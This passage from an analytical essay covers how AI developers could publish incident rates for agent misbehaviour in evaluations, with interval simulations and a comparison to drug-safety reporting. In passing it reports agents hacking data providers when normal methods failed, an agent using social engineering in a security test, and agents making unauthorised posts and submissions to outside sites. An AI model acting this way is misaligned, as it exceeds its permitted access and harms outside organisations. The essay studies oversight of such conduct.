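Anthropic could probably supply several of the missing figures from its own records. A list of the jobs that ran would be enough to count the episodes per model. Exposure would take more work, but a random sample of configuration files would give a usable estimate. Sensitivity would be the hardest to measure, because somebody would have to run the July search again on planted cases.

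A published incident rate should include examples of what its definition of an incident excludes. In October 2026 *The New York Times*, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The form was open to anyone, so the count under Anthropic's July definition would probably be zero. A definition that covered any unwanted contact with an outside organisation would give 20 actions, or one incident if they all had the same cause.

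A severity scale can also be too coarse to help. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a scale for loss of control over AI. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, including the one in which an agent used social engineering during the UK AI Security Institute's test. A rate of "Level 2 incidents" would count all three alike, so a report should also describe the harm in words.

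The urlquery records show why the row for unsuitable uses is needed. The agents that tried to hack the three data providers had ordinary tasks, such as retrieving statistics, and turned to hacking only after normal methods failed. A rate from capture-the-flag exercises, however precise, does not measure how often that happens. A developer that quoted the July rate as an upper limit for all its agents would be relying on the untested assumption that hacking tests are the most dangerous setting.

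### Combining the uncertainties

The exact interval in the form allows only for chance. An analyst can add doubts about shared causes and missed incidents by simulation. The example below estimates the number of incidents per episode from the July count. It assumes that:

- the three incidents are equally likely to have had separate causes or one common cause;
- a common cause, if there was one, always produces three incidents;
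- the search's sensitivity could be anything from 50% to 100%, with every value equally likely.

All three assumptions are invented. In each round, the analyst tosses a coin to choose between separate causes and a common cause. For separate causes, the analyst draws the expected number of incidents from a Gamma distribution with shape 3.5, the posterior after three events under the Jeffreys prior. For a common cause, the analyst draws the expected number of causes from a Gamma distribution with shape 1.5, the posterior after one event, and multiplies it by three to get the expected number of incidents. Dividing the expected number of incidents by a randomly drawn sensitivity and then by 141,006 gives one possible rate. After many rounds, the middle 95% of these rates is the combined range.

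| Uncertainty included | 95% range | Per million episodes | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 1 in 167,000 to 1 in 18,000 | 6.0 to 57 | 9.5 |
| Chance and sensitivity | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 12,000 | 7.8 to 84 | 11 |
| Chance and shared cause | 1 in 287,000 to 1 in 12,000 | 3.5 to 84 | 24 |
| All three | 1 in 218,000 to 1 in 8,300 | 4.6 to 121 | 26 |

Uncertainty about the search's sensitivity mostly moves the range upwards, because the search can miss incidents, while false positives are removed when people check every case it flags. Uncertainty about whether the incidents share a cause widens the range in both directions. If the analyst were certain that all three incidents had one cause, the upper end would be 43 times the lower end even with perfect sensitivity. So for this count, the developer would learn more from further campaigns with different partners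 than from a better test of its search.

The combined range is still too narrow in one respect, because the simulation fixes the size of a typical common cause at three when the true size is unknown. A cause like the message board that drew in hundreds of OpenAI's agents would not fit the model. The range leaves out coverage because it applies only to the 141,006 episodes that Anthropic searched.

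The simulation also leaves out exposure, because the July set could contain anywhere from six to 141,006 exposed episodes, and nobody can narrow that range without checking the configuration files. Filling in the exposure row of the form would therefore help a developer describe how its agents behave with an open connection far more than any refinement of the interval would.

### Should developers publish rates at all?

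One objection to publishing a rate is that it looks more precise than it is. "1 in 47,002" has five digits, although three incidents barely justify one digit, and headlines tend to omit the interval. A rounded range such as "between about 5 and 120 per million episodes, under stated assumptions" is harder to misquote. Withholding the rate would not prevent the problem. Anthropic published only two counts, and *Live in the Future* still turned them into yearly forecasts.

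A more serious worry is that developers can look safer by searching less thoroughly for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in the same number of episodes (all figures are invented). One developer's search has 90% sensitivity and finds nine, while the other's has 20% sensitivity and finds two. The second developer looks 4.5 times safer on the raw rates.

This incentive exists even when reports give counts instead of rates, because a company that knows of fewer incidents has a lower count. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference reflects what the two companies wrote down more than how their models behaved. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki, which outside researchers then reported. The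 Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents on its own sites when it investigated, according to a statement quoted by Willison.

Publishing sensitivity can reverse the incentive to search poorly. In the invented example, the developer that found nine incidents with 90% sensitivity has an exact upper limit of 17.1, which becomes 19 when divided by 90%. The developer that found two with 20% sensitivity has a limit of 7.2, which becomes 36 when divided by 20%. If a regulator judges developers by these corrected limits, the one with the poor search looks nearly twice as bad. A developer could still inflate its sensitivity by planting easy cases, so someone else should choose the cases. The kind of outside access Anthropic has given METR, which includes transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, would make this possible.

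Developers could also lower the rate by adding sealed episodes to the denominator. A reader of the form would notice, because the count of exposed episodes would stay the same. Adding easy tasks on an open network is harder to spot, because those episodes count as exposed. Only a breakdown by task would reveal it, and companies may resist publishing one that describes their private tests in detail.

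The hardest objection to answer is that one severe event matters however rare it is. Hugging Face needed to know what had happened to its systems, and the number of harmless episodes OpenAI ran that month was no help. Harm can also be so unevenly distributed that a rate reflects almost none of it. If 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million (invented figures), that one accounts for 99% of the damage but 1% of the count. Reporting a separate rate for each severity level reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the top level will usually contain one event or none.

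This is a good argument against publishing rates alone, but a weak one against publishing them alongside reports of single events. A detailed report of one break-in shows that the event is possible, how it happened and who needs help. But readers need a denominator to judge whether a repair worked, how many similar events may occur in the next campaign, or whether a rise in reports reflects worse agents or just more of them.

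The US Food and Drug Administration's public database of side effects collects reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers. It does not contain the number of people who took each drug, and many side effects go unreported, so the agency warns against using it to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Analysts instead compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular side effect. If 10% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, against 1% for all other drugs (invented figures), the difference is a reason to investigate, though publicity about the drug's effect on the liver could also cause it.

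Drug manufacturers send regulators periodic safety reports that list accumulated cases alongside an estimate of how many patients have used the drug, often based on sales. They still report each serious and unexpected reaction separately within days. AI developers could do the same by reporting each severe incident promptly and publishing a completed form for each large evaluation campaign. They would have better denominators than drug companies because they start every test episode themselves and can log its network access. A developer that cannot yet fill in the rows for exposure and sensitivity should publish its counts, mark those rows blank, and omit the headline rate.
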